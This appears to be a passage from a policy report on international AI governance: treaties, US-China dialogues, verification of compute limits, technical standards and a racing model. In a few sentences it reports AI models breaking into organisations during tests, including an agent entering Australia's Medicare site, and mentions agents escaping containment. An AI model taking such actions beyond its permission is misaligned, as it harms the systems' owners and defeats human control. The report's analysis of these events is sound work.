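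An agreement with little legal force can still be useful. In 1963, after messages in the Cuban missile crisis had taken hours to arrive, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct teleprinter link under a short memorandum. It has been harder to get more states to join political commitments on military AI. In February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries at a summit in Spain endorsed its principles, and neither the United States nor China was among them.

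### The Council of Europe convention

The first legally binding treaty on AI comes from the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU. Its members negotiated the text with the EU and 11 non-member states, including the United States, according to TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence*. Parties must prevent the use of AI to undermine democratic institutions, and must adopt transparency rules, including ways to identify AI-generated content.

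The EU, the United States and the United Kingdom signed the Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence in September 2024. Canada and Japan followed in February 2025 and Albania in June 2026, according to the treaty's entry in the Dutch treaty register, Overheid.nl. Ratification has been much slower. The European Parliament approved the treaty by 455 votes to 101, the Ukrainian legal site Sud.ua reported, and the EU ratified it on 15 May 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026). In September 2026 the EU was still the only party to have ratified it, according to Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026).

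The convention needs five ratifications to take effect, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, so at least three of the remaining four must come from member states. The treaty then takes effect after about three months, so even if four governments had ratified in December 2026, it could not have taken effect before April 2027.

For frontier AI, the convention's exemptions matter more than the delay. The main duties apply to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, each party may apply the same duties or choose "other appropriate measures". The convention does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect national security. Research before a system's release is also exempt, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A government could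 therefore ratify the convention and still let a developer train a far more powerful model.

Portfolio cites the lawyer Mujib Jimoh's term for such a treaty, "expressive hard law", which means that the treaty is binding in form but has so far mainly signalled support. Governments improve their reputations by signing, but they may hesitate to ratify because ratification would start the work of a conference of the parties. The conference would monitor the treaty and could gradually build expectations about what it requires.

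### The United Nations panel and dialogue

The UN includes nearly every state, but its new AI bodies can only provide information and host discussions. In August 2025 the General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity and write a yearly summary of the evidence without prescribing policy. The Assembly approved the experts in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with the United States voting against. It scheduled the dialogue for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Both bodies deal only with non-military AI.

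China wants the UN to have a central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that President Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation". So far, the two governments have made more progress by talking to each other directly.

### What the United States and China have agreed

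A first American delegation met Chinese officials in Switzerland in 2024 to discuss the dangers of AI. Four attendees told the Los Angeles Times (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026) that the Chinese side dismissed worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the discussion to American export controls. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that Beijing naturally suspected any American proposal to limit a capability was a trap.

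In Peru in November 2024, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must remain in control of the decision to fire nuclear weapons, according to The Straits Times' *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance*. The newspaper describes this as an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, but the promise was narrower, because AI could still help to detect a missile launch or recommend a target.

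Talks resumed in 2026 after Anthropic's Mythos alarmed both capitals. The governments have not always described the results in the same way.

| Summit | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May 2026 | No mention of AI in the White House fact sheet; Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a "protocol" to keep models from non-state actors | The leaders agreed to start a dialogue between governments on AI |
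| Washington, September 2026 | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue", to meet again by November, and a channel for incidents | An "AI Dialogue", to meet again in November, and a channel for incidents |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | In officials' remarks: human involvement in military decisions and "joint guardrails" | Closer communication on AI safety risks, so that AI always remains under human control |

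In May, only China presented a US-China dialogue on AI as an official result. Its foreign ministry announced the agreement four days after the visit, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), while the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) covered aircraft, beef and minerals. The September result is firmer because both governments published it. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two texts, which nearly match. Trump claimed that Xi liked the term "super intelligence", but according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, the Chinese ministry said only that it respected the American wording.

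Neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which events would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks one likely trigger is an AI agent that breaks into computers in the other country. He told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first need rules requiring their own companies to report serious incidents, and then a common threshold and technical staff.

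The United States has no such federal rule. If OpenAI's model had broken into a Chinese portal instead of Australia's Medicare site, American officials might have had nothing to pass on for weeks. Sending a warning is also risky, because explaining how an agent got in may reveal a flaw the receiver can exploit.

A channel between governments is useless if one of them doesn't answer, as happened in February 2023, when China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, therefore want the two governments to get into the habit of talking before they need to. Regular test messages about minor events would help officials learn whom to call and how much detail to expect. At the September summit the two sides also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications,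 according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

On 10 November Bessent described the incident channel as something the governments were still setting up. He expected them to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Testers could share these practices without showing each other their models. News reports of the Shenzhen summit nine days later covered the leaders' own conversation, not a session of the dialogue.

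Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that "no major military operation" should begin without a human being involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Trump said at a press conference that day that the two leaders had agreed on some "joint guardrails" (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). But VOA found no written statement containing the military pledge. The Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for AI to stay under human control, without mentioning the armed forces.

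TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how the pledge would work or be monitored. An officer who approves a list of a thousand targets in a minute is involved in the decision but hardly controls it. The pledge may also change little in Washington, where a 2023 Pentagon directive already called for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. A written version would need to define a major operation and specify what the officer must know and have time to check.

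Progress beyond this will be hard. Two weeks before the September summit, three US agencies accused six Chinese firms of distilling American models, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. The United States tightened its chip rules again just before Shenzhen. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the modest September results might be close to the most the two countries' relationship would allow.

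### Proposals for stronger agreements

In May 2023 Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then leaders of OpenAI, proposed an international authority for the most powerful AI projects, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It would inspect systems above a threshold of capability or compute, require audits and restrict how developers deploy them. Belfield proposes a less intrusive agency that would harmonise national rules and check whether each state's regulators enforce them. Governments may find this easier to accept because they would keep control of licensing, but it would depend on the honesty of regulators who might want to protect their country's developers.

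Belfield also proposes a non-proliferation agreement based on the supply condition mentioned earlier, under which only states with certified regulation could get advanced chips. This would limit who can train frontier models, but not how capable the models may become. The existing chokepoints would make it fairly easy to enforce against most countries. It would be much less effective against China, which makes some of its own chips. States without advanced chips might also resent a permanent division between those that have them and those that don't. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty faced the same complaint. It offered non-nuclear states help with civilian nuclear energy and a promise that the nuclear powers would negotiate on disarmament.

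In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) propose that a coalition led by the United States and China halt work towards superintelligence until developers can continue safely. Their draft agreement would forbid training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring of those between 10^22 and 10^24. States would have to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s.

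These limits are far below today's frontier and would have ruled out even DeepSeek-V3. Sixteen H100s running at 40% of peak speed perform about 2 × 10^23 operations a year, so they would need five years to reach the forbidden level. Small groups could therefore keep a few chips without supervision, and companies could continue running existing models on monitored machines.

The draft also restricts research, because better algorithms would undermine a limit on compute. Restrictions on research are much harder to enforce than a limit on chips, since a researcher can develop an idea on a laptop, and policing them could threaten academic freedom. Critics who doubt that superintelligence is near would think states were giving up a great deal for little benefit. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement doesn't exist yet. They believe the halt would be technically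 sufficient if states adopted it now, but less so as methods improve.

### Verifying an agreement on AI

All three proposals need verification, a way for parties to check that the others are keeping the agreement. Inspectors could start with the chips, since a large training run needs thousands of them.

**Declaring chips.** Each state would list its AI chips by model, serial number, owner and location. Other parties could compare the list with the sales records of Nvidia and Huawei, and with the output of the few factories that make processors and memory. This would work well for new chips if the manufacturers' governments cooperated, but less well for chips already sold, because nobody knows where many of the smuggled ones are. No international register exists yet.

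Inspectors can check a country's declared count of AI chips by sampling. Suppose a country declares a million H100s but has secretly moved 10,000 of them and put dummies in their place. If inspectors test 300 chips at random, they have a 95% chance (1 − 0.99^300) of finding at least one dummy. They could do this today with serial numbers and a short test program, provided they chose the chips themselves and the owner had no time to swap them.

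**Inspecting data centres.** An Nvidia H100 chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the power for servers and cooling. A site with 100,000 of these chips draws about 140 megawatts, and its cooling equipment and power lines are visible in satellite images. A site with 10,000 draws about 14 megawatts, no more than a large factory, so a government could hide it inside one. Satellite images and electricity records can narrow the search, but inspectors have to enter the building to confirm what is there.

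**Checking workloads.** Inspectors must also learn what declared chips are doing. One clue is the traffic between chips, which is much heavier in training than in answering users' questions. Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposed that chips occasionally record a fingerprint of the model's weights. The developer would give inspectors a record of the training, and the inspectors would repeat short pieces of it on trusted machines to check whether the fingerprints match.

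The hardware for such checks is not ready. Nvidia has developed optional software that estimates a chip's location from the time its signals take to reach a server, but location doesn't reveal what the chip is computing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of checks, including security features inside chips and separate monitoring devices attached to them. Many of these still have to be built and tested against a state that tries to defeat them.

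**Protecting whistleblowers.** A secret project also needs staff, any of whom might report it. If 500 employees know about it and each has an independent 0.5% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does so that year is 92%. If fear of prison cuts each person's chance to 0.05%, the chance of at least one report falls to 22%. An agreement could require confidential interviews, a secure way to contact inspectors, and asylum for those who leave. These measures need no new technology, but they are weakest in the countries that other states most want to monitor.

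### How often inspectors must look

The time a cheater needs sets the schedule. At 40% of their peak speed, 10,000 H100s perform:

10,000 × 989 trillion operations a second × 86,400 seconds × 0.4 ≈ 3.4 × 10^23 operations a day

They therefore need about 290 days to reach 10^26 operations. A cluster of 100,000 needs about 29.

Inspectors must discover the run early enough for governments to confirm the finding and act. If the run takes *D* days and the response takes *R* days, a visit must fall within the first *D* − *R* days. A cheater could start just after inspectors leave, so visits can be at most *D* − *R* days apart. If inspectors need *n* visits to be confident of finding the violation, visits can be at most (*D* − *R*)/*n* days apart. If each visit has a 50% chance of finding the violation, four visits give a 94% chance of finding it. The table assumes that a response takes two weeks.

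| Undeclared H100s | Time to reach 10^26 operations | Longest gap if every visit succeeds | Longest gap if half of visits succeed | Time to reach 10^24 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 290 days | 276 days | 69 days | 2.9 days |
| 100,000 | 29 days | 15 days | Under 4 days | 7 hours |

Yearly inspections would miss either cluster. A visit every two months might catch the smaller one, but the larger one requires almost permanent staff. Under MIRI's limit of 10^24, either cluster would finish before governments could respond, so an agreement with that limit has to prevent large unmonitored clusters from existing, which is why the draft covers clusters as small as 16 chips.

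The calculation assumes that inspectors visit places where they can notice the cheating, such as the declared sites from which the chips disappeared. If the chips were never declared, inspectors would not find any missing. A cheater could also use declared chips and pause the run during each visit, so inspectors would need records of how the chips were used between visits. Progress in algorithms shortens the schedule further. If developers could reach the same capability with a third of the compute, 290 days would become 97.

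Inspectors can tolerate only a small error, because one per cent of the world's 17.1 million H100-equivalents is 171,000, enough to perform 10^26 operations in 17 days.

### Why inspection may expose too much

Even if inspectors could detect every violation, states might not let them in. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that monitoring creates a conflict between transparency and security. An inspected state must reveal enough to convince its rival that it isn't cheating, but the same information may show the rival where to attack or how strong the state really is. An agreement is possible only if the inspected state can safely allow enough transparency to reveal cheating. If it can't, both sides build weapons even though both would be better off with a limit.

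Iraq had reason for such fears in the 1990s. In 1999 the American press revealed that US intelligence had used UN weapons inspections to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services. The United States and Britain had bombed Iraq in December 1998, shortly after the inspectors left.

For AI, the conflict between verification and secrecy may be severe. An inspector who reads a training record could learn a developer's methods or what an army is teaching its models, and one who copies the weights could take the whole model. A list of every data centre would also help a state plan the kind of sabotage described under MAIM. The same chips can switch between civilian and military work within a day, so excluding military sites from inspection would leave governments a place to cheat.

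Earlier agreements let inspectors verify one fact while others stayed hidden. Under New START, the American-Russian nuclear treaty that expired in February 2026, inspectors could count the warheads on a missile while covers hid their design. An AI equivalent might be a sealed device that measures traffic between chips and reports only whether the traffic exceeded a limit. Both sides would have to trust the device, since it could transmit the inspected state's secrets or the inspected state could tamper with it. To reduce these risks, they could build it together from parts chosen at random and destroy some samples to examine them.

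Such devices could reduce how much states must reveal to show they are keeping an agreement, and so allow deals that are impossible now. Until the devices exist, rivals can more easily agree on limits that can be checked without revealing much, such as a ban on very large new data centres, which satellites could detect.

### Comparisons with earlier treaties

The nuclear non-proliferation treaty, in force since 1970, is the usual model for AI because it combines a limit with inspectors. The IAEA bases its inspection schedule on a calculation like the one above. It aims to detect the loss of 8 kilograms of plutonium, enough for a bomb, within about a month if the material is ready for use and within up to a year if it needs much more processing. Nearly every country has joined the treaty, and far fewer states have nuclear weapons than many people feared in the 1960s. But inspectors missed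 Iraq's secret programme before 1991, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

Nuclear inspectors have two advantages that AI inspectors would lack. Plutonium is radioactive and rare outside the nuclear industry, while companies all over the world use AI chips. A state can also copy a model's weights in minutes, which it cannot do with plutonium. Controls on AI can do much less after training, so they have to work before or during it.

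The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans a whole class of weapons but has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then built the largest biological weapons programme in history, with tens of thousands of workers. Western governments learned its true size only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. The United States rejected a draft inspection system in 2001, partly because inspections might have exposed commercial and defence secrets while missing violators. This reasoning is close to Coe and Vaynman's explanation.

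Pessimists about AI treaties often cite this case. The comparison fits small models and stolen weights, which a state could hide as easily as a laboratory, but it fits frontier training less well. A biological weapons team can work in a few rooms, whereas a very large training run needs enough electricity for a town.

The Chemical Weapons Convention is a more hopeful example. It took effect in 1997 and allows inspections of ordinary chemical plants, where owners can cover equipment or switch off screens that inspectors don't need to see. By July 2023 its members had destroyed all their declared stockpiles, but Syria kept using chemical weapons after it joined in 2013. Any member can demand an inspection at short notice anywhere in another member's territory. None has done so, perhaps because it would be embarrassing if the inspection found nothing. The comparison with AI fails mainly because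 states' motives differ. By the 1990s the great powers had little military use for chemical weapons, whereas the United States and China both expect AI to determine their future strength.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 has phased out about 99% of the ozone-depleting chemicals it controls. Members restricted trade with countries that stayed out, which made joining attractive. Rich members also paid for poorer ones to change their factories. When emissions of one banned gas rose again, scientists measuring the air traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell. An agreement on AI chips could copy the trade restrictions and the payments to poorer members.

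A treaty on superintelligence could not copy two of the reasons the Montreal Protocol succeeded. Manufacturers could make money selling substitutes for the banned chemicals, but nobody has a safe substitute for superintelligence that would give a state the same power. Anyone can also detect banned gases by sampling the air, but air samples from another country would not reveal a secret training run.

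## Technical standards

Governments that want to compare test results, or check that others are keeping to a limit on AI, first have to agree on what to measure and how. They can do this in a technical standard, a document in which experts agree on how to make, describe, test or manage something. Standards are voluntary unless a law, contract or customer requires them.

In *Standards for AI Governance*, Cihon (2019) explained why some standards spread without outside pressure and others don't. Companies follow the Wi-Fi standard because a device that ignores it cannot connect to other devices. A standard that limits pollution costs a company money while other people get most of the benefit, so companies need audits, penalties or demanding customers to make them follow it. Many AI safety standards have the same problem.

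### From proposal to publication

ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies, have had a joint committee on AI since 2017. Their members are national standards bodies, one per country. A member can propose a project, which goes ahead if two-thirds of the committee members who vote agree and enough of them offer experts. A working group writes a draft, the committee comments on it, and the national bodies then vote over 12 weeks. The draft passes if two-thirds of the committee members who vote approve it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against.

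In Europe, the Commission often starts the process. It requested standards on AI on 22 May 2023, according to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. The request went to CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are the national standards bodies and electrotechnical committees of 34 countries. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, wrote the drafts, including EN 18286, the first standard written to support the EU AI Act. EN 18286 sets out how a provider of high-risk AI, such as software for hiring or policing, should manage the quality of its systems.

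In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their scope, their level of detail and how they fitted together. In October CEN and CENELEC decided to speed up the work. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that a draft could skip the final vote if the public enquiry went well, and the committee would then leave any comments for the next edition. EN 18286 still went to a formal approval vote, which closed on 11 June 2026, according to iTeh Standards' catalogue. CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July, and the Commission published its reference in the EU's Official Journal on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert. The process had taken nearly 41 months.

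National bodies appoint the experts on JTC 21. Standards bodies earn money by selling the finished standards, but the experts' employers usually pay for their time and travel. Large companies can more easily spare an engineer for several years of meetings, so the EU pays four organisations to represent other interests. The European Commission told the Ombudsman in February 2026 that these payments averaged €1.65 million a year for small businesses, €1.37 million for consumers, €833,000 for environmental groups and €366,000 for trade unions. The money covers standards in every field, not just AI. The small-business organisation leads the working group responsible for EN 18286, and experts from the consumer body ANEC contributed to the standard from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026).

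### How a voluntary standard gains force

Lawmakers can refer to a standard in legislation. Texas, for example, offers a company a defence if it finds its own breach of the state's AI law through an internal review and substantially follows a recognised risk framework. EU law goes further by giving certain standards a formal legal effect.

Buyers can write a standard into a contract. The Pentagon cites international standards in some requests for software bids and later uses them to judge whether the supplier has met the contract. Large companies make similar demands of their suppliers. By 2017, nearly 40,000 organisations in 159 countries held certificates for ISO/IEC 27001, the standard on information security, according to Cihon.

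Courts can treat a standard as evidence of reasonable care. A company that ignored a well-known safety practice will find it harder to argue that it was careful, but following the industry's usual practice doesn't always protect a company. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeals court held the owner of two tugboats liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. It did so even though few tug owners supplied radios at the time. An AI developer could similarly lose a case despite meeting an industry standard if the industry had let that standard become outdated.

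Trade rules also favour international standards. Members of the World Trade Organization must base their technical regulations on such standards where they exist and are suitable. A country that invents its own test without good reason may therefore face a complaint. But enforcement is rare. For 2015, Cihon cites some 25,000 notices of national measures but only six disputes. The rules also allow exceptions for national security. Lawyers disagree about whether the rules cover software sold without a physical product. They don't cover standards for basic research, so they would do little to spread safe methods of training a frontier model.

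### Europe's late standards

Since 1985 the EU has often written general requirements into its laws and left the technical details to standards bodies. A harmonised standard is one that these bodies write at the European Commission's request. The Commission then checks whether the finished standard accurately reflects the law, as its *General FAQ* explains. If so, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal. A provider that follows the standard then has a "presumption of conformity", which means regulators must presume that it meets the matching legal duty. A provider may choose another method, but must show that the method satisfies the law.

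The Commission can reject a poor standard but cannot rewrite its technical content. Member states and the European Parliament can object after publication. The AI Act also lets the Commission issue its own "common specifications" if the standards bodies fail to deliver.

EN 18286 covers only one of the duties on high-risk systems. The draft on logging, the automatic recording of what a system does, entered public enquiry in May 2026, 15 months late. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* gives May 2027 as its expected publication date. The cybersecurity draft was eight months late and should appear in January 2027, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*. The draft on risk management also entered public enquiry only in May 2026.

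The act's duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The regulation attributes the delay to late standards and guidance, and to member states' slowness in setting up national authorities. The new schedule is still tight. The Commission published the reference to EN 18286 about three months after the standard's adoption. If it takes as long with the logging standard, companies will have only three months between that publication and the first duties.

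If a law's duties don't apply until standards are ready, companies that dislike those duties have a reason to prolong the committee's work. Nothing in the public record shows that companies did this on JTC 21. A government can remove this incentive by preparing its own specifications and applying them if the committee misses its deadline. In February 2026 the Commission said it had no plans to write common specifications at that stage, though it might issue guidance.

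### The code of practice for general-purpose models

The postponement did not affect the duties of frontier developers. Those duties apply to providers of general-purpose models, whereas the Commission's request for standards covers only high-risk systems. For general-purpose models, a code of practice serves in place of standards. Independent experts drafted it between autumn 2024 and July 2025, with comments from about 1,000 participants. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

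Under the safety chapter, a developer writes a framework that states in advance what levels of risk it will accept. It tests each new model against that framework, normally with help from outside evaluators, and sends the AI Office a report by the time it releases the model. The code names the risks that every developer must examine, but each developer sets its own limits. Two companies could therefore find the same hacking ability in their models, make opposite decisions about release, and both comply with the code.

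OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. In February 2026, the European Ombudsman opened an inquiry into the code after a complaint. According to Digital Policy Alert, the complainant wanted the Commission to adopt the code through an implementing act, which would have given it "general validity" across the EU. The July 2026 regulation removed the Commission's power to do so and confirmed that the code gives no presumption of conformity.

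### What the main standards measure

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, describes a management system for AI. An auditor checks whether a company has a policy, assigns responsibility, assesses the effects of its systems and corrects mistakes. A certificate shows that a company has these procedures, but it does not show that its models behave safely. Anthropic received a certificate in January 2025, and such certificates normally last three years. In 2026 its models broke into three organisations during tests.

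The European Commission also considered the ISO standard unsuitable for the AI Act's quality management requirement, partly because ISO defines risk in terms of uncertainty about an organisation's objectives, while the act is concerned with harm to people. A company selling AI in Europe may therefore need to meet EN 18286 even if it has an ISO certificate.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. It groups a company's work under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. The company identifies who might be harmed, chooses ways to measure the risks, records those it cannot measure and decides what to do. A 2024 supplement adds risks from generative AI, including help with chemical and biological weapons. NIST doesn't certify companies or set a level of risk at which they must stop.

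In February 2026 NIST started an initiative on standards for AI agents. It covers security, ways for agents made by different companies to work together, and digital identities that show which agent is acting and who authorised it. An identity system would help a hospital decide which agents may read its records, but it would not restrain an agent that had escaped and was using stolen passwords. The October practices for containing agents address that problem more directly.

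China has both mandatory and recommended national standards. A mandatory one specifies how providers must label AI-generated content. A recommended standard on generative AI, in effect since November 2025, includes the tests of forbidden questions described earlier. It also says a model may refuse no more than 5% of a set of questions it ought to answer. Regulators can make a recommended standard compulsory in practice by using it when they decide whether to register a service. The standard's tests are more precise than anything in the NIST framework, but they mainly measure what a chatbot writes.

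| Document | What an assessor can check | What it leaves out for frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Policies, responsibilities, impact assessments and audits | How a particular model behaves |
| NIST risk framework | How a company identifies and handles risks | Certification and any limit on acceptable risk |
| US practices for agents, October 2026 | Logs, containment and notices to victims | Any duty to adopt them |
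| China's generative AI standard | Training data and answers to set questions | Most dangerous actions by agents, and models that stay inside the laboratory |
| EU code of practice | A developer's framework, tests and reports | A common limit for all developers |

### Two states choosing a standard

Suppose two states, A and B, have each developed a format in which AI agents identify themselves, and each is choosing which format to use. If both choose the same one, their companies can sell in both markets, and the state that developed it gains more because its companies already use it. The table gives each state's yearly gain in billions of dollars.

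| | B chooses A's format | B chooses B's format |
|---|---|---|
| A chooses A's format | A gains 3, B gains 2 | Neither gains |
| A chooses B's format | Neither gains | A gains 2, B gains 3 |

The game has two stable outcomes, or equilibria: both states use A's format, or both use B's. In either case, a state that switched alone would lose its whole gain. But the states disagree about which outcome is better, and they may fail to reach either. If they choose at the same time and each picks its own format 60% of the time, their choices match only 48% of the time. Each then gains $1.2 billion on average, less than it would get by accepting the other's format.

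A can adopt its format first, in a way that is hard to reverse. B then gets $2 billion if it adopts the same format and nothing if it doesn't, so it follows. The advantage of moving first helps explain why governments compete over standards. NIST (2019) quotes a presidential order directing US agencies to develop international standards to "promote and protect" federal priorities. The year before, a Chinese government institute had recommended that China help write universal AI standards.

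Being first works only if the other state needs the common market. If B could earn $2.5 billion by using its own format at home, it would refuse to follow. China tried something similar with wireless networks in 2003, announcing that devices sold there would have to use a Chinese security standard, WAPI. Wi-Fi was already established worldwide, foreign companies objected, and the United States pressured China, which suspended the requirement in 2004.

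A costly safety test, by contrast, creates a Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose each state gains $3 billion if both require the test and $2 billion if neither does. If only one requires it, that state gains $1 billion and the other gains $4 billion. Each state does better by skipping the test, even if the other has already adopted it. Both have reason to require it only if skipping brings a penalty of more than $1 billion, such as exclusion from a market. Governments can therefore expect to agree on incident-report formats or agent identities long before they agree on tests that delay a release.

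### Whether standards can keep up

Cihon argued for standards on the grounds that the necessary institutions already exist. Standards bodies know how to get rival experts to agree, and governments, large companies and trade law can then spread the resulting standards. A developer that publicly commits to a standard also tells its rivals something about its methods without publishing them, which might make developers less afraid that their rivals are cutting corners. Early agreements on definitions and measurements can prepare the way for stricter ones, as the 1985 convention on the ozone layer did for the Montreal Protocol.

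Cihon also warned that markets reward standards that help to sell a product, but few customers ask how a laboratory conducts its research. The July 2026 incidents, which happened during tests, supported this concern. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) repeated the complaint that most standards work dealt with markets and ethics, but it cited Cihon for the point, so it adds little independent evidence.

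Critics object that researchers don't yet know how to measure the most important risks. A standard might lock in a bad test, and developers could then train their models to pass it. This is a good reason not to set a permanent passing score for deception or loss of control, but a weaker reason to delay rules on how testers report their work. The British test of Mythos Preview described earlier consisted of only ten attempts. With 100 attempts and the same share of successes, the range for the true success rate would have narrowed to about 21–40%. Even before anyone agrees on what score is too dangerous, a standard could require testers to make enough attempts for a useful estimate and to record which tools the model had.

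The complaint that companies dominate the committees is hard to check. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, made this complaint about JTC 21, and the Commission replied that civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the committee's experts. That figure comes from a questionnaire. The Commission has no official statistics, and the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. An "independent" expert might also be a consultant with corporate clients, and even an accurate count would not show who wrote the text.

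The European Commission argues that writing standards takes people who know how companies build AI, and that companies are the standards' main users. Governments can accept this and still publish the minutes of meetings and the names of experts' employers and clients. In 2024 the EU's highest court ruled that the public interest requires access to harmonised standards that form part of EU law. The Commission says the ruling doesn't cover drafts and minutes. In April 2026 the European Ombudsman still considered the secrecy of the committee's work unresolved.

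Speed is the hardest problem. At the growth rate given earlier, the world's AI computing power increased more than fifty-fold in the 41 months that EN 18286 took. A quality system can remain useful through such growth, because companies still need to keep records and correct mistakes. But a list of dangerous skills or a test of an agent's containment may be out of date before the final vote. Governments can put the lasting duties in a formal standard and the details in a document that experts can revise within months. The EU's code for general-purpose models took about ten months to write, but it has less legal force than a harmonised standard.

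## Trade-offs among the levers

Using one lever changes what a state's other levers can achieve. For example, a chip ban may slow a rival's developers but also make the rival's government less willing to sign an agreement. A simple model of a race shows when that trade-off might be worth making.

### A model of a race between states

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, because precautions take time, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. A winner with a safety level of 0.4 therefore has a 60% chance of causing a disaster.

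Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 minus its own "enmity", which runs from 0 (it doesn't mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

Suppose two states know each other's capabilities. The leader is ahead by *d*, enmity is *e*, and the leader chooses safety *s*. The laggard can win only by cutting its own safety to just under *s* − *d*, so winning is worth about *s* − *d* to it. If it stays behind, the leader succeeds with probability *s*, which is worth (1 − *e*)*s* to the laggard. The laggard therefore stays behind as long as:

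*s* − *d* ≤ (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ *d*/*e*

The leader chooses the highest safety level that still lets it win the race, which is its lead divided by the enmity, capped at 1.

| Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 60% |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.33 | 67% |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 20% |

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, a leader that chose a safety level of 0.6 would lose, because the laggard could win with a level just under 0.4 and get a higher payoff than the 0.3 it would get by staying behind.

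Chip controls are meant to widen the lead. If they widen it from 0.2 to 0.3 but also raise enmity from 0.5 to 0.9, the leader becomes less careful. The lead has to grow by the same proportion as enmity to keep safety constant, in this case to 0.36. Halving enmity doubles the leader's safety without any change in the lead. Armstrong and colleagues treat enmity as fixed, so the claim that chip controls raise it is an added assumption. Nobody has measured either quantity for the United States and China, and the model cannot show whether the actual controls have backfired.

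The model also makes many simplifying assumptions. It assumes that safety always slows a team down, although in reality some safety research improves products. The team with the highest score always wins, only the winner can cause a disaster, and a disaster is equally bad for everyone. Each team chooses its level of safety only once, and no team can steal another's AI model, sign an agreement or pass a law.

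### What rivals know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues' formulas support a weaker claim than their best-known finding, which is that more information makes the race more dangerous. The table applies the formulas to two teams whose capabilities are random numbers between 0 and a maximum, *µ*. When *µ* is high, skill matters more than cutting corners.

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows both |
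|---|---|---|---|
| *µ* = 2, enmity 1 | 0% chance of disaster | 33% | 42% |
| *µ* = 0.5, enmity 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

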